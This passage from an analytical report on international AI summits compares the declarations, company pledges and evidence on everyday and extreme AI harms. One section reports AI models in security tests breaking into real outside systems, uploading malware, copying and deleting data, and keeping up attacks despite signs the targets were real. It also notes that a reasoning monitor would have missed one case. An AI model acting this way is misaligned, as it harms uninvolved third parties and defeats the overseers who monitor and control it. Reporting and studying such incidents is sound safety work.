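| What a bad result requires | More safeguards or, in the extreme case, no development or release | Nothing specified |
| What the company publishes | Its safety framework, without sensitive details | Aggregated usage findings |

The largest difference is that the New Delhi pledges have no equivalent of the Seoul thresholds. The Seoul signatories set their own thresholds, but an outsider can at least ask whether a model has crossed one. If a New Delhi signatory tests its model in Odia and finds that 30% of the medical answers are wrong, it can still release the model without breaking its pledge, because it has tested in a neglected language.

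It would also be hard to show that a company had broken the promise to improve its testing. A company that tests in 20 languages this year and 21 next year has improved, but the new language might have fifty thousand speakers or fifty million, and the new test might be good or useless.

Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, are more enthusiastic, calling the language pledge a "massive step forward" after years of work by researchers and advocates. Yet they also explain how little a company could do and still satisfy it. They cite a Microsoft Research review that found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Companies often fill such gaps by translating English tests, but a translated test may cover the wrong topics. Tuberculosis, for example, is common in India and much rarer in the West. If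 only two of the 500 questions in a translated medical test are about tuberculosis, a model that gets both wrong loses just 0.4 percentage points, so it could score very well while being dangerous to a large group of Indian patients.

Bhatia and colleagues prefer tests that local experts help write. In India, community health workers helped design Samiksha, a set of medical tests, and told the developers which terms patients use and how long they want answers to be. Bhatia and colleagues also want companies to publish their results regularly and to let independent researchers run tests, because companies that currently offer access can choose their own evaluators. The thirteen signatories did not promise to involve local experts, publish results regularly or allow independent testing.

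The usage pledge has even less to do with harm, since the companies agreed to publish findings about what people do with AI but not about how often it fails them. Abhishek Singh told Transformer that governments could use the data to plan training for workers, and that he wanted something like what Anthropic was already publishing. At least one signatory was therefore promising to continue an existing practice.

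The two pledges would be much more useful together. If a company reported that people asked its chatbot a million health questions a month in Odia, and its tests showed that the chatbot answered 70% of such questions correctly, anyone could estimate the harm:

1,000,000 × (1 − 0.70) = 300,000 wrong answers a month.

This works only if the company publishes both figures for the same language and subject, and if the test questions resemble the ones people ask. A usage figure for all of India and an accuracy figure for "Indian languages" would not be enough, but a company could keep its word by publishing only those.

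### The four declarations compared

Singh and colleagues counted references to "AI safety" in the four declarations and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 at Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. The table below gives a new count of the main text of each, excluding titles, headings and lists of countries. The new count uses the UK government's copy of the Bletchley Declaration, the leaders' declaration in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the Paris statement from the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, and the New Delhi Declaration from India's Ministry of External Affairs.

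| Word or idea | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul leaders, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safety" | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| "Safe" | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| "Safety" and "safe" together | 15 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| "Risk", including "risk-based" | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Catastrophic harm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias or fairness | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deceptive content, disinformation or information integrity | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
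| Human rights | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Adopting AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Singh and colleagues seem to have counted both "safe" and "safety", since the combined counts match their figures for three of the four summits. Their figure for Seoul is two higher than the combined count, possibly because they included "safe" in the declaration's title and the word "safeguards". The difference does not affect the trend.

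Longer texts tend to have higher raw counts. The Bletchley Declaration is about twice as long as the Seoul Declaration, which used "safe" and "safety" more often per hundred words. But length doesn't explain the zeros in the last column, because the New Delhi text is longer than Seoul's.

Seoul's column also understates that summit's concern with extreme risks. The leaders said nothing about catastrophe in their declaration, but they did note the companies' commitments. The ministers' statement, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published on the same page, mentions chemical and biological weapons.

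The governments' view of companies also changed. At Bletchley, they gave some developers a strong responsibility for safety. In the leaders' text at Seoul, this became the "particular responsibility" of organizations that develop and deploy frontier AI. In Paris, governments noted the voluntary promises companies had already made. In the New Delhi text, which uses the word "voluntary" ten times, they recognized the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policies that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest".

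### A text about adoption

The New Delhi Declaration contains nothing about discrimination, deepfakes, privacy or human rights, and the words "harm" and "risk" do not appear in it. The table therefore does not support the view that governments in New Delhi replaced extreme risks with everyday harms. At Bletchley, governments called fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias urgent, in a paragraph that also covers human rights, accountability and deceptive content. Bletchley, the summit best known for its concern with catastrophe, thus produced a fuller statement about everyday harms than New Delhi, which was supposed to put them first.

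Leaders had already dropped catastrophe, bias and fairness from the main declaration at Seoul, and none of these subjects returned in Paris. The New Delhi text also omitted safety, human rights, information integrity, consumer protection and gender equality, all of which the Paris statement had mentioned.

Governments instead wrote mostly about the spread of AI. They referred six times to adopting it, and also to its "diffusion", "scale-up" and "wide-scale" use. They said that AI should be trustworthy because this is "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". This is the development argument, but it omits what goes wrong when people can't rely on AI.

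The declaration disappointed some organizations. Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American digital-rights group, went to India with dozens of other organizations from the Global South to ask for ways to make AI systems meet human-rights standards. It called the distance between those discussions and the declaration "evident and alarming". CPPR places India closer to the American position than to Europe's because India emphasized opportunity much more than risk.

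The declaration does not mention transparency, usage data or multilingual models, although Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* praises its emphasis on them. Usage data and multilingual testing are in the companies' commitments, which governments did not sign.

There are good objections to reading so much into a word count. Bletchley's two references to bias and fairness both appear in one long list, and a government can add a word to a list without committing to anything. Governments at Bletchley also wanted people to use AI widely in health, education and farming, although they did not call this "adoption". And the New Delhi text addresses some problems that people in the Global South regard as harms. It covers job losses indirectly, through retraining, as well as the energy that AI consumes and the exclusion of poor countries from computing power. Segun and colleagues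 count effects on jobs and the environment as safety issues, so on their definition the declaration has more to do with safety than the table suggests.

These objections weaken the contrast with Bletchley but do not remove it. Lacking access to AI is a different problem from being harmed by it. Wider adoption would not help a woman whose loan application an AI program wrongly rejected.

The omissions may also reflect what so many governments could agree on, more than what India or its working group cared about. Human rights, for example, are not mentioned. China's presence cannot explain this, because China endorsed the Bletchley and Paris texts, which each refer to human rights three times. The objection might have come from Russia, Iran, Cuba or Myanmar, which were new to the list of endorsers in New Delhi, or from the United States, which had returned under an administration that had refused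 to sign in Paris.

The more specific language about harm went into documents that fewer governments had to accept. The Commons framework, which 22 countries endorsed, covers methods for reducing bias and auditing AI systems, while the declaration that 90 countries endorsed does not mention bias.

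## What recent evidence shows about everyday and extreme harms

Supporters of the two positions disagree about which harms are real and how soon they will come. Shortly before the New Delhi summit, Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission told Transformer, speaking of extreme harms, that "the worst has not come true" over the previous two years. He also said that officials knew the risks remained, and mentioned Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to one another.

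### What two quiet years could show

Singh's claim was literally true, and it still is ten months later. Nobody has reported a mass-casualty attack carried out with AI's help, or an AI system that people could not bring back under control. But two years without a disaster are weak evidence about how likely one is. If the chance of a disaster is *p* each year, the chance of two years without one is (1 − *p*)², which is 98% when *p* is 1% and 81% when *p* is 10%.

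At the 95% confidence level researchers often use, two quiet years rule out only values of *p* above about 78%. In the earlier expected-loss example, the disaster outweighed the everyday deaths once its annual chance passed 0.02%. Ruling out a chance that small would take about 15,000 quiet years.

Officials had other evidence in February 2026. The week before Transformer's article appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, published the same month, described criminals and state-linked groups using general-purpose AI in real cyberattacks. In one of its forewords, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called safety and security "critical priorities" and said that the world's methods of managing AI risk were still immature, so Singh's remark is a poor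 guide to the Indian government's overall view.

In January 2026, before Singh's remark, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems during a security test. Nobody knew until Anthropic found the record in August. The break-in was far from the worst that could happen, but the calm Singh described was partly due to nobody having looked for such incidents.

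### Sexual images made without consent

Many everyday harms had already occurred by then. Some of the best data are on non-consensual sexual images made with AI. The largest figure comes from UNICEF's early February statement *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026): at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had disclosed that someone turned pictures of them into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some of these countries, the rate was one child in 25.

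UNICEF worked with Interpol and ECPAT, a network that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children. The researchers questioned one child aged 12 to 17 and one parent or caregiver in each household, and chose the households to represent all or nearly all of each country. The 1.2 million figure is therefore an estimate from samples, and it leaves out younger children and those who don't know that a picture exists. Some other children probably did not want to tell an interviewer.

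A team led by RMIT University in Australia surveyed more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports that 7% had experienced such abuse since turning 18, and that almost 87% of the victims described at least one effect on their health, relationships, work or finances. The 7% includes people who had only received threats and covers all of adult life, so it is not comparable with UNICEF's single-year figure.

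Men in this survey reported the abuse far more often than women (10.2% against 3.8%), though women reported worse effects. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, found the opposite pattern among politicians. Of the 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union who were audited, 138 women and nine men appeared in deepfake pornography or were linked to it.

Both results may be right, because the methods detect different things. An audit finds material that anyone can look up but misses the picture that a blackmailer sends only to the victim. A survey can pick up such private threats, but not cases where people don't know that fake images of them exist. A government that relied on either method alone could easily misjudge who needs help.

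Official reports would give a much lower total than surveys. ICMEC Australia's *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking* describes a nationally representative survey of 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18. AI was involved in more than a quarter of cases where someone shared sexual images without consent. Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026) reports that only 13.2% of the victims of online sexual abuse had told a teacher, doctor, counselor, helpline or police officer, while 18.7% had told an AI chatbot.

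The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to get them removed, identified 6,310 AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026. It had found 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The 40% in the headline compares six months with twelve. The 2026 count is 2.8 times the average for a half-year of 2025. Some of that rise could come from better searching, and the number of images does not measure the number of children affected. UNICEF's estimate of victims is about 190 times as large as the foundation's half-year count of images.

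UNICEF chose countries from a range of regions, but the other figures come from Europe, Australia and the United States. Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *‘It’s still abuse’*, describe research on the subject as very limited even there. Bengio and colleagues put the share of people using AI below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The problem is not necessarily small in those regions, because people who never use AI can become victims if someone else has a photograph of them.

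### Fraud and wrongful official decisions

AI-aided fraud is harder to count. Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases of scams, fraud and blackmail, but limited systematic data on how common or severe they were. A person who loses money after a fake phone call often cannot tell whether AI produced the voice, and the bank that records the loss may not know either. Any total for AI-aided fraud therefore depends on a guess about what share of all fraud involved AI. There seems to be no estimate as well founded as UNICEF's for deepfakes.

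Wrongful official decisions leave records, but outsiders often see those records only after a court or inquiry intervenes. Australia's Robodebt scheme spread people's yearly income evenly over the year and demanded money back from those whose benefit claims did not match. The scheme was unlawful, and in 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. In the Indian state of Telangana, officials cancelled the food-ration cards of families flagged by a program that combined government databases. The Supreme Court ordered a review, which found that thousands of the families had been eligible.

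Neither program involved frontier AI. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, so researchers who count only harms from machine learning would leave out one of the best-documented cases of harm by an automated system. Their total would also be far smaller than if they counted harms from all automated decisions.

Policing figures are even less informative. For example, the Ugandan police's count of arrests made with face-recognition cameras does not show how many of those arrested were misidentified. An auditor would need the outcome of every arrest and a record of everyone officers stopped and let go. If the police do not keep such records or refuse to share them, the official number of errors can be zero however often the cameras fail. The lack of figures from much of the Global South therefore does not show that the systems there work well.

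### Models that broke into real systems

Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for loss of control. They also warned that AI agents carry greater risks than chatbots, because agents act on their own and people have less chance to step in before something goes wrong.

Several agents then went wrong outside the laboratory. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, in the incident that affected Hugging Face. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) nine days later. By September Anthropic had also found the January incident, bringing its total to four.

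All four happened during exercises where a model had to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake left them connected. As is usual in such tests, the models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that released models have.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour and was run by 15 real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The model then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into a company's systems but stopped when it identified them as unrelated to the exercise. An early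 version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

Ross McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, saw these events as containment failures in which the test environments leaked and ordinary security practice would have stopped the damage. Anthropic at first took a similar view, calling the incidents closer to operational failures.

In September, Anthropic changed its assessment after rerunning parts of the tests. When researchers altered the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

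A separate incident also suggests that containment failures alone are not to blame. In August, the British government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for loss of control (ability, harmful tendency and access) are useful for judging how strong the evidence from these incidents is. The models got their access by mistake and showed a limited kind of harmful tendency. Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. The models could break into some poorly protected systems, but resisting people who are trying to shut them down would take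 far more ability.

Anthropic tested whether its monitoring programs would have caught the incidents. The programs that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. But a program that reads a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. The model apparently was not trying to deceive anyone.

In a simulated version of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The incidents therefore do not show that the danger rises steadily with each new model. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models attacked only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was simulated. The company's usual pre-release tests had not revealed that behavior this serious was possible.

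The four cases also can't be used to calculate a meaningful rate, because most of the roughly 481 million transcripts Anthropic searched came from tests in which the model had no way to reach the internet. Nearly all this evidence comes from the company that made the models. METR is now investigating independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

### The rise in AI-aided attacks

While the models in Anthropic's tests did harm that nobody had asked for, criminals and governments were using AI to attack people deliberately. On 3 November 2026 Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. AI was helping people find far more software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks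 in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attacks had affected organizations in several sectors. The attackers combined software that security professionals had designed to test defenses with cheap open models or access that resellers had obtained illicitly.

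The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses was new and that the tools did nothing a typical attacker could not already do, although they worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost less. It added that the tools are easy to detect for now, and that good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

This is good evidence that AI has made ordinary attacks easier to carry out, but it is not evidence of catastrophe. "A marked rise" is also imprecise, and an agency that relies partly on victims' reports will hear of more cases once victims know what to look for. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC assesses that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

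The attacks weaken the assumption that monitoring frontier models is enough to prevent misuse. Companies at the Seoul summit promised to watch for dangerous capabilities in their own frontier models, but these attackers used cheap models that anyone can download. A company can keep its promise while someone else misuses an older or cheaper model.

More serious attacks may follow. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) includes a warning that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Such infrastructure is already under attack. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the agency dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure or the organizations supporting it in the year to May 2026. It believed about 75% of them were linked to states. Those figures cover all cyberattacks, with or without AI, and predate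 the rise that the agency reported in November. They could serve as a baseline for measuring how much AI adds.

These events provide little evidence about the risk of biological weapons, because a model's skill at breaking into computers does not measure how useful it would be in a laboratory.

### Comparing incidents with near misses

A household survey counts people whom AI has already harmed, while a capability test or a near miss concerns harm that has not happened. To compare them, a government has to know how often a near miss turns into a disaster. Aviation authorities can estimate this because they have records of many near misses and enough crashes, whereas AI has had some near misses but no catastrophes.

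Suppose investigators record ten serious near misses with AI every year. Suppose also, as in the earlier expected-loss example, that a disaster would kill 50 million people and everyday failures kill 10,000 a year.

| Share of near misses that become disasters | Annual chance of a disaster | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 500,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.02% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 500 |

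Every row has the same ten near misses, so counting them more carefully would not help a minister choose between the rows. Studying them might help, because evidence that only luck had prevented worse damage would make the higher rows more plausible. Anthropic has a finding of this kind from a test in which its internal research model stopped attacking once it identified its target as real. When researchers reran the test from earlier points, the model usually went on attacking.

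Even this calculation works only because the hypothetical everyday failures kill people, which most of the real failures in the surveys do not. There is no agreed way to weigh a false debt or a sexual deepfake against a small chance of death, and people who agree on all the figures can still disagree about which harm is worse.

Governments also have detailed accounts of a few near misses but only thin data on millions of victims, though the data on victims is more independent. Anthropic could use its own model to search hundreds of millions of transcripts because it had kept them. No ministry can do the same for people whom a computer has wrongly refused a benefit, since many never complain and some don't know a computer was involved. Researchers who survey victims, however, usually have no product to defend, while much of what the public knows about the models' break-ins comes from the companies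 responsible.

With both kinds of evidence, people who search harder find more. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents, and the Internet Watch Foundation's total depends on what its analysts can find. A rising count may mean that the harm is growing, that someone has started to look for it, or both. A country may also report no incidents because nobody there has the job of finding them.

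### Attacks on hospitals and banks

Some harms can be both everyday and extreme. When attackers lock a hospital's records, doctors postpone operations and patients may die. The NCSC has said that cyberattacks "have human costs". An attack on a hospital is an everyday harm because it hurts ordinary people who have no say in how the hospital protects its computers. But governments at Bletchley also listed cybersecurity among the frontier risks that concerned them most, and an attack on enough hospitals at once would be a catastrophe.

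The difference lies mainly in how many hospitals fail together. Imagine a country with 100 hospitals, each of which has a 5% chance of a crippling attack in any year. If their systems are separate, attackers will shut down about five hospitals a year, and ambulances can take the patients to the others. Now imagine that all 100 use the same supplier's software, and that each year there is a 5% chance that someone will use a flaw in it to shut them all down. The average is still

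0.05 × 100 = 5 hospitals a year.

But these losses come all at once, about every 20 years, and the ambulances have nowhere to go. Someone who looked only at the long-run average would see no difference between the two countries. In most years, the country with shared software would look safer, because none of its hospitals would have been attacked.

The Mythos 5 incident was a small example of such dependence, since the 15 systems that ran the model's software had all downloaded it from the same public repository. Banks also depend on shared systems. When a fraudster uses AI to empty one customer's account, the bank can refund the money. But if the same skill let someone disable a payment system that every bank uses, millions of people might be unable to buy food or receive their wages.

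The basic security measures that the NCSC recommends would help in all these cases, because neither a petty thief nor a hostile state can exploit a flaw that has been patched. They do less about dependence on a single supplier, which one hospital or bank cannot remove by protecting its own computers.

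## Whether the wider agenda made the summits more legitimate

Even critics of the New Delhi summit generally accept that it included people whom Bletchley had left out. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit* welcomes the first summit in the Global South as a sign that a handful of companies and northern countries cannot settle AI's future alone. But including more people does not necessarily give them more say, so wider attendance alone does not show that the summits became more legitimate.

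### What legitimacy requires

A forum is legitimate if the people whom its decisions affect have good reason to accept those decisions. That depends on

- participation: whether the states and groups with something at stake take part;
- process: whether those who take part have a fair chance to shape the decisions;
- results: whether the decisions serve the people they affect.

Political scientists similarly divide legitimacy into input (who participates), throughput (how decisions are made) and output (how good the results are). A town council that lets every resident attend its meetings but writes the budget in private beforehand does well on input and badly on throughput. A closed committee of doctors may still do well on output by writing excellent rules on vaccines.

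Wider participation can make good results harder to reach. Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University, describes this tension at the United Nations, where including every country makes a forum legitimate but also makes it harder to agree on anything substantial. Suppose each government has a 1% chance of refusing a particular sentence, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is

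0.99²⁸ ≈ 75% with 28 governments, and 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 40% with 90.

Real governments bargain and follow their allies, so the true odds will differ. Still, a text that every government must agree to tends to lose its most contentious sentences as more governments join.

### Which countries and people took part

The number of countries endorsing the main text rose from 28 at Bletchley to 90 in New Delhi, partly because of who was invited. The Bletchley text was a declaration by the countries attending, so its total mostly reflected Britain's guest list and is a poor guide to how many other governments would have agreed to it.

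A broad agenda did not guarantee broad support either. France chose one for the Paris summit, but the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration. Both endorsed the New Delhi text, as did China and the rest of the G7, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). The American endorsement is especially important because of the country's share of AI computing power. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. But the United States and Britain had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so New Delhi only regained their support, which the narrower agenda had already had.

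The gains for the Global South are clearer. A developing country hosted the summit for the first time. Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Guatemala and other countries that had no part in Bletchley endorsed the text, although Nigeria and South Africa did not.

Endorsing a declaration does little to correct the older imbalance in who writes the rules and tests the systems. Nearly two-thirds of the governance documents in the research that Sengupta cites came from Europe, the United States and China, which have about three-tenths of the world's people. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said in New Delhi that Kenya was the only Global South member of the international network of safety institutes, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). Others may follow, since the Centre for Communication Governance's *Exploring AISIs for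 the Global South* includes India and Brazil in its survey of existing and upcoming institutes.

Thigo also said that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies". If he is right, most European governments are outsiders too, and counting countries does not measure the largest imbalance, which is between that small group and everyone else.

Attendance figures are even less useful. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives 600,000 recorded participants for New Delhi, just over 1,000 for Paris and 100 for Bletchley, while Brookings puts New Delhi's figure at 300,000. Most of the people counted in New Delhi were visiting a huge exhibition and took no part in negotiations. The summit also coincided with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away.

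### A research network for the Global South

On 20 February, the last day of the summit, a group of research organizations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The session's title had described it as an "AI Safety Research Network", so "trust" replaced "safety", as it had with the Commons. The *GCG Annual Report* (2026) of the Global Center on AI Governance, one of the founders, lists fifteen members, including an African languages hub run by Masakhane, the Brazilian institute ITS Rio and the AI lab of Cognizant, an American technology company.

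Urvashi Aneja, whose Digital Futures Lab is another founder, argued at the launch that many developing countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. Civil-society groups could do some of this work, since they work close to where people use AI and can notice failures that laboratory tests miss. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman whose waters break, which some local languages describe with a phrase that literally means "thrown away water". A chatbot that took the phrase literally could miss an emergency.

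Wider participation can therefore improve the results as well as being fairer. Brookings' *A new writing series re-envisioning AI safety through Global Majority perspectives* similarly argues that safety research will miss important problems if it leaves out most of the world's cultures and languages.

For its first year the network planned multilingual tests, a classification of gender-related harms, guidance for governments that buy AI, work on evaluation methods, and a study of whether AI health tools help clinicians. In May it announced a Global South AI Safety Report, which it hopes to publish before the Geneva summit in 2027, according to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026). It also asked the UN to support independent evaluation, so that the world would not have to rely on what companies report about themselves. On 8 July it presented the report's outline for comment in Geneva,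 according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026).

That is reasonable progress for a network less than five months old, but it consists of plans and advocacy, which a health ministry cannot use to test a chatbot. Much work also remains, since Masakhane works on only 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 documented languages. Balaraman Ravindran, who had chaired the summit's working group on safe AI, warned at the launch that several similar networks were starting at once and would need to coordinate.

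### Who was in the room

Critics objected more sharply to the process than to who was invited. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026) says strong engagement with civil society and affected communities was "woefully absent from the start".

The most specific complaint concerns 19 February, the day the companies signed their commitments. According to Alanoca and Okolo, the former White House adviser Alondra Nelson observed that the main discussions excluded civil-society organizations that day, when the heads of the big technology companies were there. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, also held a roundtable for chief executives. Nelson was speaking on a panel that the organizers had scheduled for the last session of the last day, in a distant room.

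The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, analysed the India summit's official programme and side events. It found that the organizers' talk of "democratization" had not led to more space for subjects such as privacy and discrimination (cited in Sinha, 2026, *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*). DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) adds that workers' organizations lacked robust representation.

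Access to company leaders matters at these summits because it is hard to get elsewhere. In January, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues observed in *Reframing Impact* (2026) that technology chief executives attend the summits while "studiously" ignoring other forums on global governance. This has since become less true. Tanner and colleagues report that AI executives had lunch with the G7's leaders in June and joined a new commission set up by the UN's telecommunications agency.

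The organizers can point to real efforts at inclusion. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, said that opening the summit to the public was an attempt to democratize it. No earlier summit had admitted people without an invitation. The best evidence for the organizers is in Global Network Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities* (2026), which says that the initiative and a research center at National Law University Delhi helped 52 civil-society leaders, mostly from the Global South, attend. The Indian government accredited four of the partners' seven preparatory events. It also recognized their 17 February conference, where about 40% of participants came from civil society, as an official part of the summit.

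The partners also contributed to two of the summit's expert groups, and they believe this helped shape the companies' promise on multilingual AI. If so, this work gave them more influence than sitting near a chief executive did. Partnership on AI wants civil society to be present where officials negotiate and draft the outcomes, and the expert groups came fairly close to providing that for the companies' pledges. There is no similar evidence that civil society helped shape the declaration. According to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026), a coalition of digital-rights groups reported that the summit had not meaningfully taken up grassroots organizations' recommendations, which included transparency obligations and independent oversight.

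The Global Network Initiative has technology companies among its members, so it is not neutral. Google and Amazon, which both signed the pledges, sponsored the conference. Yet its summary also supports the critics on one point, describing the discussions at a separate civil-society forum on 16 February as "largely absent from the main Summit proceedings".

Bletchley was much more exclusive, but the few critics who got in may have had better access. Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* says that civil-society groups joined roundtables there with ministers and the leaders of the largest AI companies, though those groups still complained about the standing given to a narrow section of the industry. A host that invites 100 people can put a critic at the same table as a chief executive. In New Delhi, hundreds of critics held their own conference and had little access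 to the main one. It is therefore hard to say that the wider agenda improved the process.

### What the critics said about the results

In Amnesty's statement on the summit, Erika Guevara Rosas, its senior director of research, called AI summits "largely irrelevant and ineffective at advancing binding rights protections". She contrasted the host's language with its conduct, citing Amnesty's research on face recognition in Hyderabad and on the automated welfare system in Telangana that wrongly cut families off. Amnesty wants governments to ban technologies incompatible with human rights and to give the public a real say in which systems governments adopt.

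These are serious criticisms of India and of the summits, but they are weak evidence about the effect of the wider agenda. Amnesty complains that no summit, including Bletchley, has produced binding protections. Derechos Digitales similarly found the New Delhi summit "not at all different" from its predecessors. If every summit failed this test, the wider agenda cannot have changed the result.

In an AFP report carried by Free Malaysia Today, Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". She argued that its wide support, especially from the United States, which had declined to sign in Paris, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and did not meaningfully protect the public.

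This inference is partly sound, because a government that rejects global governance of AI would hardly have signed a text that imposed duties on American companies. But the declaration plainly imposes none, so the American signature adds little. The signature is weaker evidence that the industry approved the agenda, because governments with very different attitudes to the industry also signed. The European Union has a binding AI law, and Britain had objected to the Paris text partly because it did too little about national security. Companies may also approve of useful measures, such as better tests in Odia. Kak's case would be much stronger with evidence of what companies asked governments to add or remove.

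Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, was more positive. He told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that the most important thing was to have any at all. He wanted countries to turn them into binding law.

### Whether voluntary wording was the price of a broad text

Defenders of the declaration reply that far fewer would have endorsed a text with obligations. Brookings points to the declaration's "voluntary" and "non-binding" language and suggests that the United States may accept such cooperation even while it opposes international rules. The Indian government wanted a long list of endorsers and delayed the text's release by a day to collect more names. DFRLab adds that earlier summits were designed to produce practical results, such as the safety institute Britain launched at Bletchley, rather than binding standards.

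Voluntary wording cannot fully explain why the United States endorsed the New Delhi text, however, because the Paris statement was not binding either and the United States refused to sign it. The New Delhi text also dropped several subjects that the Paris statement had covered, such as human rights, and some of those omissions may have mattered more to the United States than the word "voluntary" did. At the summit, the United States and India also signed a separate declaration promising an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", and the United States may have endorsed the host's main text as an accompanying diplomatic courtesy.

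Whether it was worth accepting a weaker text to get the signatures depends on what they led to. 9DASHLINE's *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* argues that India gave up more than it gained, because by aligning itself with the United States it lost an opportunity to build an alliance of the Global South. A weak text can still be valuable if it brings governments into work that they later take further, but it is worth much less if they sign and do nothing.

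### Two explanations for the long list of endorsers

Governments may have signed because they felt included, since the text dealt with what they wanted from AI and a country like theirs had hosted the summit. They may also have signed because the text imposed no obligations on them. Many probably had both reasons, and the signatures alone don't show which mattered more. To find that out, one has to look at what governments did when taking part required them to give something up.

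| Evidence | If governments felt included | If the text merely asked nothing of them | Known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | They pay for the summit's initiatives | They praise the initiatives without funding them | No sign of government budgets for the Trusted AI Commons outside India |
| Staff | They lend experts to the shared work | They leave the work to the host | India hosts a small secretariat, and volunteers supply the material |
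| Use of the Commons | Ministries test systems with its tools | Few governments join, and fewer use it | At most 21 of the 90 endorsing countries also endorsed it, with little sign of use |
| Conduct at the UN | They pursue the same aims there | They drop the subject | They again asked for access and capacity |

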